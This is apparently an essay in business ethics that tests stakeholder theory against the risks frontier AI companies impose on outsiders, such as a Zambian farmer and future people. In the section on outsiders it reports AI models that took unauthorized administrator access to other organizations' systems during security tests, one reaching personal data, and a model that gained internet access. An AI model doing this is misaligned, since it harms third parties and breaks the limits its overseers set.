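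Gibson concluded that a corporation must consider its duties to everyone it affects, including the powerless. This conclusion is broader than the cases that support it. The fishing families are identifiable, and the company has already harmed them and profited from it. The farmer in Zambia meets none of these conditions until the catastrophe happens, and the company may not exist afterwards to treat her fairly.

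Ng (2019), in *Should all Stakeholders be Treated Fairly?*, moved the boundary in the opposite direction. Ng argued that even employees struggle to prove what a company owes them, because when a team makes something together, a manager can't observe how much each member added. Moral claims are uncertain too, because nobody can legally force managers to honor them. Ng asked how anybody's claims could become definite enough to create an obligation of fairness.

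Ng's answer was "directness", which has two parts. An exchange is close when the parties know each other well, and relation-specific when one of them has made an investment that is worth much less elsewhere. A parts maker that has dealt with one carmaker for twenty years and built its machines to fit that carmaker's engines has an exchange that is both close and relation-specific. Because the two firms work closely, the carmaker can see what the parts maker contributes, which Ng calls accountability. The carmaker can also trust the parts maker to keep its word, since it would lose a lot by leaving, and he calls this reliability. In Ng's view, a firm owes fairness to stakeholders whose claims have become legitimate in this way.

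This is stricter than Phillips's principle. Phillips would count a casual laborer who spends one day unloading the carmaker's trucks, because she has contributed and the company has accepted her work. Her claim is much weaker on Ng's account, because she has no close relationship with the company and has invested nothing in it. People outside the company altogether have an even weaker claim.

Ng's argument also seems to confuse whether a claim exists with whether a manager can verify it. If I borrow $20 from you and we both forget how much it was, I still owe you $20. Similarly, a worker is still owed for her effort when no one can separate it from the rest of her team's output. Directness may be a good predictor of whose claims managers will recognize in practice, but Gibson and Derry objected to that bias.

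Gibson and Ng both appeal to fairness but reach nearly opposite conclusions about outsiders. Gibson asks who bears the burdens of the company's success, whereas Ng asks who has a relationship with the company that can support an obligation. Appealing to fairness alone therefore can't settle whether people at risk are stakeholders.

### Responsibility through social connection

Many powerless people are connected to a company only indirectly. A woman may sew shirts for a subcontractor of a subcontractor of a famous brand. Phillips discussed such arrangements in *Ethics and Network Organizations* (2010) and identified three grounds on which companies deny responsibility, namely that they had no connection with the people affected, no control over what happened, or no knowledge of it. Each extra link in the chain makes all three denials easier.

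The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) that people and institutions have obligations of justice because they take part in social processes that produce unjust results. She called this the social connection model and developed it further in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011, after her death.

She contrasted it with the liability model familiar from the law, in which a judge looks back at a particular harm, finds the person who caused it by breaking a rule, and orders punishment or compensation. Nobody else is held responsible. This works when a factory owner locks the fire exits, but it works less well for the low pay and long hours that result when thousands of retailers, factories and shoppers each look for a good price. They may all have followed the rules, and nobody can trace one worker's poverty to one shopper's purchase.

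On Young's model, everyone whose ordinary behavior keeps the system going shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is mainly for what happens in the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. Young included the victims. She thought garment workers share responsibility for fighting bad working conditions and ought to organize, although they are not to blame for those conditions.

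Phillips and Judith Schrempf-Stirling examined the model, aiming to strengthen it, in *Young's Social Connection Model of Responsibility and Organizational Ethics* (2022). Their main claim about companies is that a firm may be liable for how it treats its direct stakeholders while having a social connection responsibility to people in the same society who are not its stakeholders. For example, a company is liable for child labor in its own supply chain, and if children work elsewhere in the country, it shares a responsibility with others to help change the conditions that make child labor normal.

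This gives non-stakeholders more than Phillips's 2003 theory did. In that theory, a company owed them natural duties, which have most force when they forbid an action. Now the company also has a reason to take positive steps on their behalf, even if they have contributed nothing, though they remain non-stakeholders.

Phillips and Schrempf-Stirling stressed that the responsibility is voluntary in two ways. It arises from taking part in a system, not from being born into one, much as a company acquires obligations of fairness by accepting benefits. Those who have it also largely choose how to meet it. Phillips and Schrempf-Stirling cautioned that the model loses what makes it distinctive as "recommended" gets closer to "required". An outsider therefore can't demand that a particular company do a particular thing for her.

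A victim may be able to demand an explanation. Young held that people who share a responsibility must account to each other for what they have decided to do. Since victims share the responsibility, a company must explain itself to them too. This is more than a non-stakeholder gets from the discourse test, though a company apparently meets Young's requirement if it explains why it has chosen to work on some other injustice.

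The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski raised a dilemma for the model in 2012. If a company is responsible because it participates wrongly in an unjust system, its responsibility is just liability. If it is responsible because participating gives it a chance to improve things, the explanation fails, since some participants have no such chance and some outsiders do. Phillips and Schrempf-Stirling answered that Young was explicitly interested in participation that is not wrongful, which deals with the first half of the dilemma. They could answer the second half by saying that responsibility comes from participation itself and that power only affects what each participant should do about it, as Young seems to have thought. Zwolinski would presumably still ask why blameless participation should create any responsibility.

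Young had called her model "more" forward-looking than backward-looking. Phillips and Schrempf-Stirling proposed making it entirely forward-looking, using the past only to understand how an injustice arose and what might work against it. Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, had already objected to the emphasis on the future, partly because people learn by confronting the harm they have done. Phillips and Schrempf-Stirling accepted that their version does not cover compensation. If a worker dies in a factory fire, her family has to seek redress through liability.

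They also noticed what they called a minor paradox. Young thought people could meet their shared responsibility only by organizing. But an organization can make plans and have specific duties, so the more people organize, the more they become liable in the ordinary way. They concluded that the two models overlap and that cases can move from one to the other, for instance when a new law creates a duty or the harm is grave enough.

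They were harder on ignorance. They argued that a company that adds layers of subcontractors to avoid knowing who makes its shirts contributes to the injustice, and that a model of responsibility that allowed this would itself be irresponsible. Companies that honestly don't know must be open to finding out. Unlike Phillips's earlier procedure, this requirement would have given the manager whose solvent drifts downstream a reason to look for the families there.

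Social connection is still an odd fit for people whom one company puts in danger. Phillips and Schrempf-Stirling said that when a company directly violates human rights, its social connection responsibilities are secondary. On that view, the evicted hamlet should rely on liability. But liability, as Young described it, concerns harm that has already happened, while social connection concerns harm that nobody in particular is causing. A company that runs a dangerous plant and hasn't yet had an accident may have broken no rule and injured no one, but the danger clearly comes from that company.

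### The theory's liberal foundations

Phillips returned to the main criticism in "Stakeholder Theory and Human Rights", written with Schrempf-Stirling and Harry Van Buren, whose 2001 consent proposal was one of the early responses to Phillips's work. In 2026 the article was forthcoming in *Philosophy of Management*, and its abstract was on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. In the abstract, they acknowledge that critics say stakeholder theory struggles with responsibilities to exploited people beyond a company's direct business relationships. They call this criticism understandable but misguided, and attribute it to a lack of explicit reference to the theory's deeper liberal foundations.

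The abstract gives the conclusion but not the argument for it. Freeman and Phillips had made a related argument in *Stakeholder Theory: A Libertarian Defense* (2002). They held that at least one strain of the theory has deeply libertarian roots. Libertarians think people have strong rights over themselves and their property, which nobody, including the state, may override for the general good. Freeman and Phillips used these ideas to defend what they called "stakeholder capitalism".

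One can build an argument from there, though the three authors may do it differently. A company owes its workers fairness because they have cooperated voluntarily. Their cooperation is voluntary only if they were free to refuse, which requires that they already had a right to their own labor. That right can't come from the company's cooperative scheme, since they needed it before they could join. Nothing about the right is special to those who joined, so people who never joined must have it too. A company that accepts Phillips's account of what it owes its workers is therefore committed to respecting the rights of people with whom it has no dealings.

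The argument is strongest for forced laborers, whom Phillips's principle leaves out. They fail its test because the company took away the freedom the test depends on, so the company can't use that failure as a reason to owe them less.

This argument gives distant people rights, but it doesn't make them stakeholders. Everyone has these rights, so if they conferred stakeholder status, everyone would be a stakeholder in every company, which would undo the rest of the theory. Phillips still seems to want a narrower category. His papers in progress in 2026 included "Three Conditions for Stakeholder Identification", with Freeman and S. Clark-Hamel, and another on the boundaries of the theory.

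So the new reply resembles the limited-scope reply, but it is better in one respect. In 2003 Phillips and his co-authors said that a company's other duties come from outside stakeholder theory, which left a manager free to accept the theory and be vague about those duties. If the theory presupposes everyone's rights, she can't consistently do that. They also said that stakeholder theory doesn't depend on any single comprehensive moral doctrine. That is compatible with presupposing everyone's rights if the theory's foundations are liberal in Rawls's later sense, in which people with different religions and philosophies can share the same basic political principles.

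The reply answers the complaint that the theory cannot condemn a company that exploits distant people. But Derry, Gibson and Chowdhury also wanted companies to consider powerless people when deciding what to do. A right that limits a company's choices is valuable, but it does not make its holder one of the people for whose benefit the company makes them.

Another open question is how much the rights require. In April 2025, Phillips discussed the project with his two co-authors at an online event on business and human rights. The announcement, OMT's *Essential Conversations in Business and Human Rights (BHR)* (2025), was posted on the message board of the Academy of Management's organization theory division. It lists questions for the audience about whether the field rests on liberalism, how broad its positive duties are if it does, and whether it is safer to think of rights only as prohibitions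 on violating them.

The answer matters greatly to exploited workers. Suppose a seamstress accepts fourteen-hour days because the only other work in her district pays less. Nobody has forced her or stolen from her, so a libertarian may find no violation of her rights. Protecting her requires a right to decent conditions and somebody with a duty to provide them, which libertarian principles don't establish. Rawls and other liberals would go further, though Rawls would place most of that duty on her society's institutions.

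People whom a company might injure are better off under the libertarian version, because injuring people is the plainest violation of their rights. But the libertarian version is less clear about risk. Nozick admitted that actions that only risk violating someone's rights pose a serious problem for a theory of natural rights. He didn't want to ban everything that might hurt somebody, and he thought compensation could justify some risks but not others.

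### Rights-holders instead of stakeholders

Some critics would replace the term "stakeholder" with "rightsholder." Ken McPhail (2022), an accounting scholar at Manchester, made this case for corporate accountability in *From Stakeholder to Rightsholder Perspectives*. He argued that stakeholder theorists have never agreed on why stakeholders' claims count, and mentioned Phillips's principle as one of several attempts to explain it. In his view, human rights provide the missing basis because international law recognizes them, they are fairly specific, and neither the company nor the local community decides what they are.

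McPhail also pointed out that a company can't offset one right against another. A mining firm that drives people off their land doesn't make up for it by building a school. Stakeholder management, by contrast, is largely about balancing interests, and a manager who has learned to do that may see the school as a reasonable settlement.

Others now propose replacing the stakeholder approach with a "rightholder theory." They object that stakeholder theory treats people as interests for managers to handle and lets managers decide how much each one matters. Rightholders would have claims regardless of their power over the company, and those claims would impose obligations on it directly. Phillips could agree with nearly all of that, since he already thinks outsiders have moral claims that don't depend on power. The disagreement is over whether companies should organize their decisions around those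 claims or around the claims of people who contribute.

Van de Ven's problem of a missing criterion also applies to this proposal. McPhail himself asked how companies should negotiate between competing claims when each is supposed to override all others. A miner's right to work can conflict with a villager's right to clean water, and calling both of them rights doesn't settle which one a manager should put first.

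Calling people rights-holders instead of stakeholders also does not guarantee that companies will pay attention to them. Under the UN's Guiding Principles, companies are supposed to carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out how they might harm people's rights and acting to prevent it. The University of Geneva's *Reframing Human Rights Due Diligence Through the Capability Approach*, a summary of a 2025 article by Schrempf-Stirling and her colleagues, describes the practice as procedural and focused on risks to the company, with little real participation by rights-holders. The article recommends judging due diligence by whether it increases what rights-holders are actually able to do and be, an idea taken from the economist Amartya Sen.

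The deeper difficulty is that everyone holds rights in relation to every company, and a company needs to know whose rights to check before it builds a plant. The obvious answer is the people whose rights the plant might violate, which is close to Clarkson's risk criterion. That criterion lacked a threshold. Human rights supply part of one by helping to identify which risks are serious enough to count, such as a risk to someone's life but probably not a risk to the view from her window. They don't settle, however, how likely the harm must be.

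## Who would count as a stakeholder of a frontier AI company

By their own account, frontier AI companies put many lives at risk. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, American law required it to tell investors what could go wrong. It spent 93 of the filing's 335 pages on these risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They included ordinary ones such as losing staff, but also "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

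In a prospectus, a company describes dangers as threats to its investors. Anthropic wrote, for example, that its models might improve too fast for its safety measures, which could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), also thought Anthropic was downplaying the danger, while Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the filing's risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz and Mills may both be right, since hardly any other company mentions extinction to its investors, and the filing is still milder than Amodei's own estimate.

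According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The farmer's family could then have a valid claim to compensation that nobody is able to pay.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has written more about precautions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains how the company confines models during research, monitors them when its own staff use them, and guards against misuse after release. That autumn it had paused training of its most capable models for eleven days because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. A few hours earlier, Amodei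 had announced a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model, mainly to improve its security and alignment, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

Outside experts give a wide range of estimates, partly because they answer different questions. In May and June 2026, a panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predictions. Many airliner crashes kill more than 50 people, so a disaster of that size could happen without affecting the farmer.

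*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarizes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Spread evenly over fifty years, 5 percent is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or a hundred times the risk that the fabric factory's fumes imposed on the valley. Nobody can check these estimates against past catastrophes, but they would have to be many times too high for the risk to be trivial.

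More than a billion people use AI. The other seven billion or so are as exposed to a global catastrophe as the users are.

### The people who contribute

The table applies Phillips's three questions, about contribution, power and a contributor's concern, to the groups around a frontier AI company. The conclusions are inferred from the procedure he published in 2003 and are not his own.

| Group | Status | What decides it |
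| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | Normative | The company has accepted their money |
| Staff and contract workers | Normative | The company has accepted their work |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Normative | The company has accepted their goods and services |
| Paying users | Normative | The company has accepted their fees |
| Free users | Normative or derivative | Whether the company gets data or advertising revenue from them |
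| Towns that host data centers | Usually normative | Whether the company sought the town's help |
| Authors of training data | Any of the three | Whether they licensed their work and, if not, whether they can sue |
| Governments | Normative or derivative | Whether they are customers or only have power over the company |
| Campaigners | Derivative | Their influence, or a contributor's concern for their cause |
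| People who have never used AI | Derivative or non-stakeholder | Their political power, or a contributor's concern for them |
| Future people | Non-stakeholder, with exceptions | Whether a contributor cares about them |

Investors are the easiest case, although even here the procedure gives an odd result if managers apply it literally. Anthropic explains on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it will sell some of the shares and existing holders will sell others, and that it will receive nothing from the holders' sales. Two people could each spend $1,000 on identical shares, and only one of them would have given Anthropic any money. It is sensible to treat the other buyer as taking over the seller's claim, as someone who buys a debt does. The early investors also probably paid more because they expected to be able to sell.

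Suppliers contribute on an enormous scale. Mills put Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion. Phillips wanted groups that contribute more to have more voice, so cloud companies would have a great deal. They and the investors also bear most of the cost when a company slows down. If Anthropic delays a model for six weeks to make it safer, the farmer is among those who gain, but under Phillips's principle her gain isn't a fairness reason for it. Managers would have to justify the delay by the staff's and customers' own interest in safety, or by a natural duty.

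Contract workers show that being poor or far away doesn't exclude someone from being a normative stakeholder. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI paid the outsourcing firm Sama to have workers in Kenya label descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI's systems could learn to recognize them. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that the workers took home less than $2 an hour. Sama employed them, but OpenAI ordered and used their work, so they look like normative stakeholders. They may be as poor as the farmer and nearly as far from California. A miner in Zambia's Copperbelt whose copper ends up in a data center's cables is a harder case, because several merchants and manufacturers stand between him and the AI company, and none of its managers sought his work in particular.

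Free users give the company something if it trains models on their conversations or shows them advertisements. In August 2025 Anthropic told people with personal accounts that it would train on their chats unless they opted out. A student who leaves the setting on has contributed, though whether she did so voluntarily depends on whether she noticed it. If she opts out and sees no advertisements, the company gets little from her beyond a higher user count to show investors. She has accepted a benefit, so any obligation of fairness is one she owes the company. Free users as a group are still derivative stakeholders, because they can affect the company by leaving for a rival.

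Suppose the farmer's nephew in Lusaka asks a chatbot one question about fertilizer and leaves the setting on. He now seems to have a claim of fairness against the company that his aunt lacks. If his claim is proportional only to his contribution, it is negligible. But the broader standard from the 2005 review of Phillips's book also counts a stakeholder's risks. Under that standard, the nephew's exposure to a global catastrophe would count in full because of that one question, while his aunt's equal exposure would not count at all. A defender of Phillips would do better to say that such a small contribution doesn't make anyone a stakeholder, though the 1997 principle sets no minimum.

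Towns with data centers raise the question of whose contribution a company has accepted. Abilene, Texas, gave tax breaks to the developer of a campus where OpenAI rents computing power to train and run its models. OpenAI didn't receive the tax breaks, but it presented the campus as the flagship of its own building program, so it can hardly claim that only the developer has obligations to the town. A household in the next county whose electricity bill goes up because of the campus has contributed nothing that anyone asked for, but it can complain to the state's regulators, which makes it part of a derivative group.

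### Authors of the training data

A model learns from an enormous amount of text that other people wrote, and the companies plainly accepted this benefit. Anthropic, for instance, downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, then bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. These deliberate acts easily meet Simmons's test for acceptance. It is much less clear that the authors contributed voluntarily.

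In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some nonfiction authors $2,500 each to let an AI company train on their books, and left the choice to them. A historian who signed is a normative stakeholder, much like a supplier, but one who refused is not. News publishers that sold OpenAI access to their archives are also suppliers.

Most authors never received an offer, and several have sued. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without the owner's permission. He held that scanning books it had bought was also fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement covered past conduct and did not license future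 training.

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he wrote that the authors' lawyers had made the wrong arguments and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics that its models could reproduce. *The New York Times* raised the same question for journalism when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft over its articles in December 2023.

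These cases don't settle whether the authors are stakeholders, because a use can be lawful and still leave a debt of fairness. Phillips's wording supports both answers. In his 1997 principle, the voluntary act is the company's acceptance of the benefit, which favors counting the authors. In his 2003 book, he also asks whether the other party voluntarily contributed. A novelist whose book Anthropic took from a pirate site did not, so by that test she is not a normative stakeholder. The company would then owe an author fairness if it paid for a license, but not if it took the same book without asking.

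Phillips could say, as he did about forced labor, that taking the book is wrong for other reasons, but the principle of fair play gives a better answer. Copyright is a cooperative scheme. Readers pay for books and refrain from copying them, writers keep writing because readers pay, and the scheme survives if most people keep the rules. A company that downloads the books for free takes advantage of everyone who paid, much as Cullity's passenger takes advantage of the people who bought tickets. On this view, the company owes something to the authors and paying readers as members of the publishing scheme, even if they have no part in the company's own scheme. Buying the printed books comes much closer to doing its share. Authors can still object that they agreed to the scheme's rules before anyone knew that a machine could learn from a purchased copy and then compete with them.

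People who write for the web fall between the licensed historian and the pirated novelist. Wikipedia's editors knowingly publish under a license that lets anyone, including a company, reuse their work if they give credit and share any adapted version on the same terms. An AI company that trains on the articles has therefore accepted a voluntary contribution, and it can free-ride by doing nothing to keep the encyclopedia going. I would count the editors as normative stakeholders, though an editor who only had human readers in mind might reject the description.

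Someone who posted cooking advice on a forum in 2009 did not agree to its use in training AI models. OpenAI published instructions for blocking its web crawler in August 2023, but people had no real chance to object to the use of data the company had already collected. Their silence therefore does not count as consent under Donaldson and Dunfee's test.

Whether authors who didn't contribute voluntarily count as stakeholders depends on their power. The authors in the Anthropic case could make the company pay $1.5 billion, so they were at least derivative stakeholders. The settlement covered only books with a timely registration with the US Copyright Office, so a Zambian novelist whose book was in the same pirate library but never registered in the United States got nothing. If she has no other way to put pressure on the company and none of its contributors has heard of her, she is a non-stakeholder,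 although the company used her book in the same way.

### Three attempts to bring everyone in

If the seven billion people who don't use AI had contributed to the companies in some way, they would all be normative stakeholders.

People who build AI often argue that everyone will benefit from it. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that OpenAI wants "a future where everyone can have an excellent life". If that happens, the farmer will benefit, as she did when a model helped to end the epidemic, and under fair play this could only give her an obligation to the company. The benefit might help to show that the risk was worth taking on her behalf, but that is an argument for exposing her to the risk and does not make her a participant in the scheme.

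A better version of the argument starts from the languages and knowledge the models were trained on, which billions of people built up over centuries. If a model can answer in Bemba, a language of northern Zambia, that is because people like the farmer have kept the language alive. In this version, the benefit at least goes in the right direction, from her to the company. But Phillips requires a sacrifice or contribution to a cooperative scheme, and she gave nothing up by talking to her neighbors. She also had no way to withhold the language, so her position is like that of the river that supplies the mill. Every dictionary publisher benefits from speakers in the same way, and it would be strange if all those speakers were its stakeholders.

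Another argument is that every company depends on public order and infrastructure, which other people pay for. If this makes everyone a stakeholder in Anthropic, it also makes everyone a stakeholder in a bakery, which needs roads, police and trusted money too. The word "stakeholder" would then be as empty as Phillips feared. Counting only the taxpayers who fund these things avoids that result but leaves out the farmer. Including her would require appealing to something like peace between nations, to which she contributes by living quietly, and then any firm that exports goods would owe her fairness too.

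A narrower version of this argument fits AI companies in particular. Altman wrote that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. He said, for example, that models that make it easier to create a pathogen would need "a society-wide approach" to defense, and he described releasing models in stages so that society can adapt to each. OpenAI is therefore counting on other people to do some of the work that makes its releases tolerable. A volunteer who spends her weekends fixing flaws that AI has exposed in the free software she maintains is doing part of that work, and so is a health ministry that watches for new diseases. The company has asked for this help and benefits from it, so both have a reasonable claim to be normative stakeholders. The argument would include the farmer only if she took on part of the burden, for example by reporting dead livestock to a disease-monitoring program.

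The companies' own mission statements seem to offer the most. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Evan and Freeman wanted managers to owe that kind of duty to every stakeholder. OpenAI's duty goes far beyond fairness in proportion to contribution, and it includes the farmer whether or not she has contributed anything. In the 2026 filing, Anthropic stated its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

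Whatever the farmer gets from these statements comes from the companies' promises, not from fairness. A company that had promised nothing would not owe her the same, even if its models were just as dangerous. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to some purpose besides profit. Elon Musk's xAI was one too, but it gave up that status in 2024. The farmer's standing with the two companies now differs for a reason unrelated to the danger she faces.

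Ordinarily, only the person to whom you made a promise can release you from it, but a company can also revise its promises without asking the people they concern. Euronews (2026) compared OpenAI's charter with the principles Altman published in April 2026. Both say that the technology should benefit all of humanity, but the new text omits the charter's sentence about a fiduciary duty. Altman did promise to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change, which is more than most companies offer. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's wording has changed too. Its 2021 incorporation document named the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later ones name humanity's long-term benefit. That change looks harmless and may even be better for future people, but the beneficiaries had no say in it.

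The law gives outsiders a position closer to a stakeholder's, but they can't enforce it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, its stated purpose, and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". The last phrase is close to Evan and Freeman's definition of a stakeholder, and the farmer would fit it if a catastrophe affected her. But under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to the affected people, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balancing. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders.

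The promise probably matters most because of the people who did contribute. Donors gave money to OpenAI when it was a charity, and researchers chose Anthropic over better-known employers, partly because of the companies' stated purposes. If the companies accepted those contributions on that understanding, they owe it to the donors and staff to keep their word. The farmer would benefit, much as the river does when the mill keeps its agreement with the farms, but her protection would last only as long as the contributors insisted on it.

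### People on the outside

None of these arguments makes everyone a normative stakeholder, so people who have given the companies nothing have to rely on their own power or on a contributor's concern for them. Under Phillips's definitions, being endangered by AI does not by itself make someone a derivative stakeholder.

Governments have the most power, and their status can change quickly. According to Nolan, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The US government had been a normative stakeholder as a customer and became a derivative one when it stopped buying, though managers probably spent more time on it than before. Zambia's government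 has no comparable power over a Californian company, so it would need to act with many others to count as a derivative stakeholder.

Campaigners often get their influence from officials. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions, including that its charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, keep control of the business. A year later critics published the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which grades the company on those conditions. They object that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business. These critics are not normative stakeholders, because OpenAI never asked for a report card, but they are derivative ones if the attorneys general read it and act.

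A retired teacher in Sacramento may never have used AI either, but managers have a reason to heed Californian voters like her. Her single vote gives her no real power over a company, but she belongs to an electorate whose legislators can regulate it, and Anthropic told its investors that regulators might intervene after a safety failure. The farmer belongs to a group of seven billion people who could ruin an AI company if they acted together, but they have no legislature, court or organization through which to do it. Derivative stakeholders must have power they can actually use, because if belonging to a group that could act in theory were enough, everyone would be a derivative stakeholder of every company.

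A person harmed by an AI system can go from non-stakeholder to derivative stakeholder overnight. Mills reported Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered, took administrator access and reached an individual's personal information. Unless that person was a customer or an employee, they were a non-stakeholder before the test, assuming nobody at the company had them in mind. Afterward, they could affect the company by suing it or going to a reporter. Under Phillips's procedure, managers would therefore start paying attention to them at about the time when care could no longer help.

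The proxy rule gives the farmer her best chance of counting as a stakeholder, and it may work better for her at an AI company than at most others. Nolan quoted Anthropic as acknowledging that worry about catastrophic risk exists even "within our organization". Many people at the frontier companies took their jobs because they were afraid of what AI could do to humanity. Their concern is much stronger than the general goodwill most workers feel toward strangers, so it could plausibly make everyone on earth a derivative stakeholder of their employer.

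The farmer would have status through concerned staff only while they stayed, and only for the dangers they worry about. If the staff most concerned about catastrophe resigned, she would lose her status at the company where she had most reason to want it. And someone who fears human extinction may care less about a disaster that kills two million people in southern Africa but spares everyone else, even though the farmer would die in either case.

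Future people depend entirely on the proxy rule. Someone born in 2090 can't have contributed to a company in 2026, and can't vote, sue or organize a boycott then. If the company survives, she may later become a customer and therefore a normative stakeholder, but that gives its managers in 2026 no fairness-based reason to consider her interests. In 2026 she is a non-stakeholder unless an employee, investor or customer cares what happens in 2090.

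## Does the exclusion of people at risk refute the theory?

Phillips's procedure gives the person born in 2090 no standing at the AI companies of 2026 unless a contributor happens to care about her, and the farmer is not much better placed. A critic can turn this into a reductio:

1. A frontier AI company exposes some people to a serious risk of death, although they have contributed nothing to it.
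2. If Phillips's theory is true, then X holds of those people.
3. X is unacceptable.
4. So Phillips's theory is false.

Someone who thinks AI is harmless will reject premise 1, but the critic could make the same argument about a badly run chemical plant. The argument is valid, so the dispute is about X. X can't just be "they are non-stakeholders", because that is only a classification, and the critic has to show that something bad follows from it.

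There are three candidates for X. In the permission version, the company may impose the risk. In the ranking version, the company should put the claims of the people at risk below those of its suppliers and customers. In the dependence version, those people's protection depends on their own power or on a contributor's concern for them.

### The permission version

Almost nobody thinks a company may risk strangers' lives however it likes, so premise 3 is hard to dispute here. But premise 2 is vulnerable to the limited-scope reply, because a company that owes someone no fairness doesn't therefore have permission to endanger her.

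This depends on the theory really being limited. In *Whither Stakeholder Theory?*, Hasnas (2013) used only the language of leading stakeholder theorists to try to state the theory's basic prescriptions, and the type of organization they apply to, in terms that supporters and critics could both accept. Phillips needs a limit on the type of duty. A limit on the type of organization wouldn't help him with the farmer, because a company that sells AI services is surely among the organizations he had in mind.

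Writers who claim a wider scope for the theory can't use that limit so easily. Hargrave and Smith (2026), in *A Good Story but not the Whole Story*, pointed out that Freeman and his collaborators offer stakeholder theory as an ethics of capitalism as well as of business, and objected that a firm is only one of capitalism's institutions. An ethics of business concerns the aims of managers, while an ethics of capitalism concerns how to design many institutions together and divide moral responsibilities among them. An ethics of capitalism that left out the people companies endanger would be seriously defective. Phillips has usually claimed less, although he helped Freeman defend "stakeholder capitalism" in 2002.

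Hargrave and Smith suggested that stakeholder theorists give more attention to what firms owe to the legal and economic institutions around them. An AI company might then have a duty to help build a regulator strong enough to stop it. This would help the farmer only if the regulator also took account of people in Zambia. Rawls's natural duty of justice fits this proposal well, because it includes helping to set up just arrangements that don't exist yet, as long as doing so isn't too burdensome.

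To complete the limited-scope reply, Phillips also needs an account of when a company may put strangers at risk. Rawls's duty not to injure is too general to provide one. Nozick thought a believer in rights couldn't just ignore risks below some probability. If stealing even a pin violates your rights, no harm is too small to count, and it would be odd if some probabilities of harm were too small to count.

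In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) started from the right not to be put at risk by others and asked what can override it. He reached his answer by amending a series of rules. The simplest allows a risk whenever the total benefit outweighs it, which would let a factory's owners endanger a neighbor purely for their own profit. A stricter rule allows a risk only if the person who bears it gains more from it than she loses. That would ban driving, because drivers put strangers at risk without benefiting them.

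Hansson therefore let people exchange risks. You may endanger me by driving if I may endanger you in the same way. The exchange can also be indirect, as when you live beside a factory whose product I use and I live beside one whose product you use. But a society could arrange its exchanges so that one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He concluded that we may expose someone to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

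Under this rule, the company needs a reason why the farmer in particular should bear the risk, and she must get a fair share of the advantages. Showing that AI does the world more good than harm isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007, revised 2022) still presents the rule as part of a solution, and adds that the system may have to make up for social inequalities caused by disease and disability. A farmer who sells her maize locally and gets almost nothing from AI receives far less than the rule requires.

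The company could answer that the relevant system is the whole world economy, which also gives her vaccines and a phone network. If the system is broad enough, almost any single risk becomes part of a good bargain. Hansson noticed a similar problem with cost-benefit decisions, where the result can depend strongly on how people group the decisions. His rule doesn't specify how much to group together.

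In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) objected that it is hard to tell whether exchanged risks really balance. Pedestrians who never drive, for example, don't impose a matching risk on drivers. He proposed looking at the type of risk instead. Driving is permissible because a careful driver can control the danger. It is generally wrong to impose serious risks that nobody can control, or risks that seem controllable but would harm a great many people if something went wrong. He allowed three exceptions: the people at risk agree, somebody's more important right takes priority, or running the risk is the only way to prevent a greater one.

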